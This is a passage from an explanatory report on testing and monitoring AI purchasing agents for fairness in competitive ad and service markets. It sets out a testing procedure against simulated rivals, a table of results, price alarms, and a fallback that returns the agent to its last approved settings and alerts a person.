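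*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Groups of nine agents saw the same record, and each agent chose which resource to use. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 5.1 of eight jobs when every agent's prompt contained the same number. They completed 7.3 when each agent got a different number, because their choices varied more. Gemini's groups also did better with different numbers, but Haiku made the same choice under every condition. Updating ad campaigns' bids at different times and in small steps might help in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested it.

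Correcting each system separately can also miss their combined unfairness. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that small amounts of unfairness can add up when several systems each give the same group slightly less. They suggest that systems deciding together could offset one another's gaps. For example, if one job ad reached 55% men and a similar one reached 55% women, the two together would be balanced.

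Competing employers would have trouble balancing job ads as a whole, because agents that coordinate their bids may be colluding, which the same report treats as a separate danger. A platform is better placed to do it, since it already runs the auctions. It should measure the combined result, because making each decision-maker fairer can widen the overall gap, as Gradwohl and colleagues found with lenders.

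### Testing an agent against rivals

Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues point out. That can't reveal a price effect, and Dwork and Ilvento proved that fair parts can make an unfair whole. The test has to include rivals. The council could test its agent like this before giving it any money:

1. Choose the groups, the result that matters and the largest acceptable gap. Write these down before running anything.
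2. Build simulated rivals. Simple programs that draw their bids from past prices are enough for most runs. For agents that haggle in words, the code for Magentic Marketplace is public, but the tester would have to add rival buyers who pay more for one group.
3. Make both groups equally valuable and equally expensive. If the results are still unequal, prices aren't the cause, and the tester should look for a fault in the agent's predictions or habits.
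4. Raise rivals' demand for one group in steps and change nothing else. Then swap the groups.
5. Repeat the test with a smaller budget, with several copies of the agent, and with rivals that respond to what it does.
6. For each group, record the results, the spending, the failed attempts and the price of the most expensive purchase.

The fourth step measures how quickly an objective fails. For the neutral $14 campaign, it gives these results:

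| Extra amount rivals bid for B | A impressions | B impressions | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 3,742 | 3,742 | 50% |
| 0.1 cents | 3,808 | 2,808 | 42% |
| 0.2 cents | 4,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| 0.3 cents | 4,301 | 1,301 | 23% |
| 0.4 cents | 4,690 | 690 | 13% |
| 0.5 cents | 5,148 | 148 | 3% |

Each extra 0.1 cents lowers B's share by eight to ten percentage points. If the council found a similar pattern and required a share of at least 40%, its objective would meet that requirement only when the difference in price was small.

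Language models give different answers from one run to the next, so a single run proves little. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and Paliskara and colleagues usually ran each scenario 20 times. Repeated runs get expensive, since running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once each with a team of Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A tester can save money by using simple rivals for most runs and language-model rivals for the last few.

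Once the agent is in use, it needs alarms on prices as well as results. Suppose the $14 campaign must deliver equal impressions to both groups, and rivals' bids for B rise by 0.1 cents. B's share stays at 50%, so an alarm on that share doesn't go off, but the average price of a B impression rises from 0.34 to 0.43 cents and each group gets 12% fewer impressions. Average prices can also hide a skew, so if the platform reveals failed bids, the share of bids that win in each group is a better warning.

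The organisation must also decide what happens when an alarm goes off. Hammond and colleagues cite the circuit breakers that stop trading on financial markets when prices move too far. Stopping the council's agent would leave both districts without insulation visits, so it would be better to return the agent to its last approved settings, within the same budget, and alert a person.

The council should repeat the test when it changes the agent's model, when a large new buyer arrives, and before any season when demand usually changes. It should also test against sellers that learn. The agents in Magentic Marketplace didn't learn from earlier trades, but real builders might work out that the council's agent must book half its visits in district B, and raise their prices there. A limit on the extra price the agent may pay would protect the council, as long as the builders don't discover the limit.
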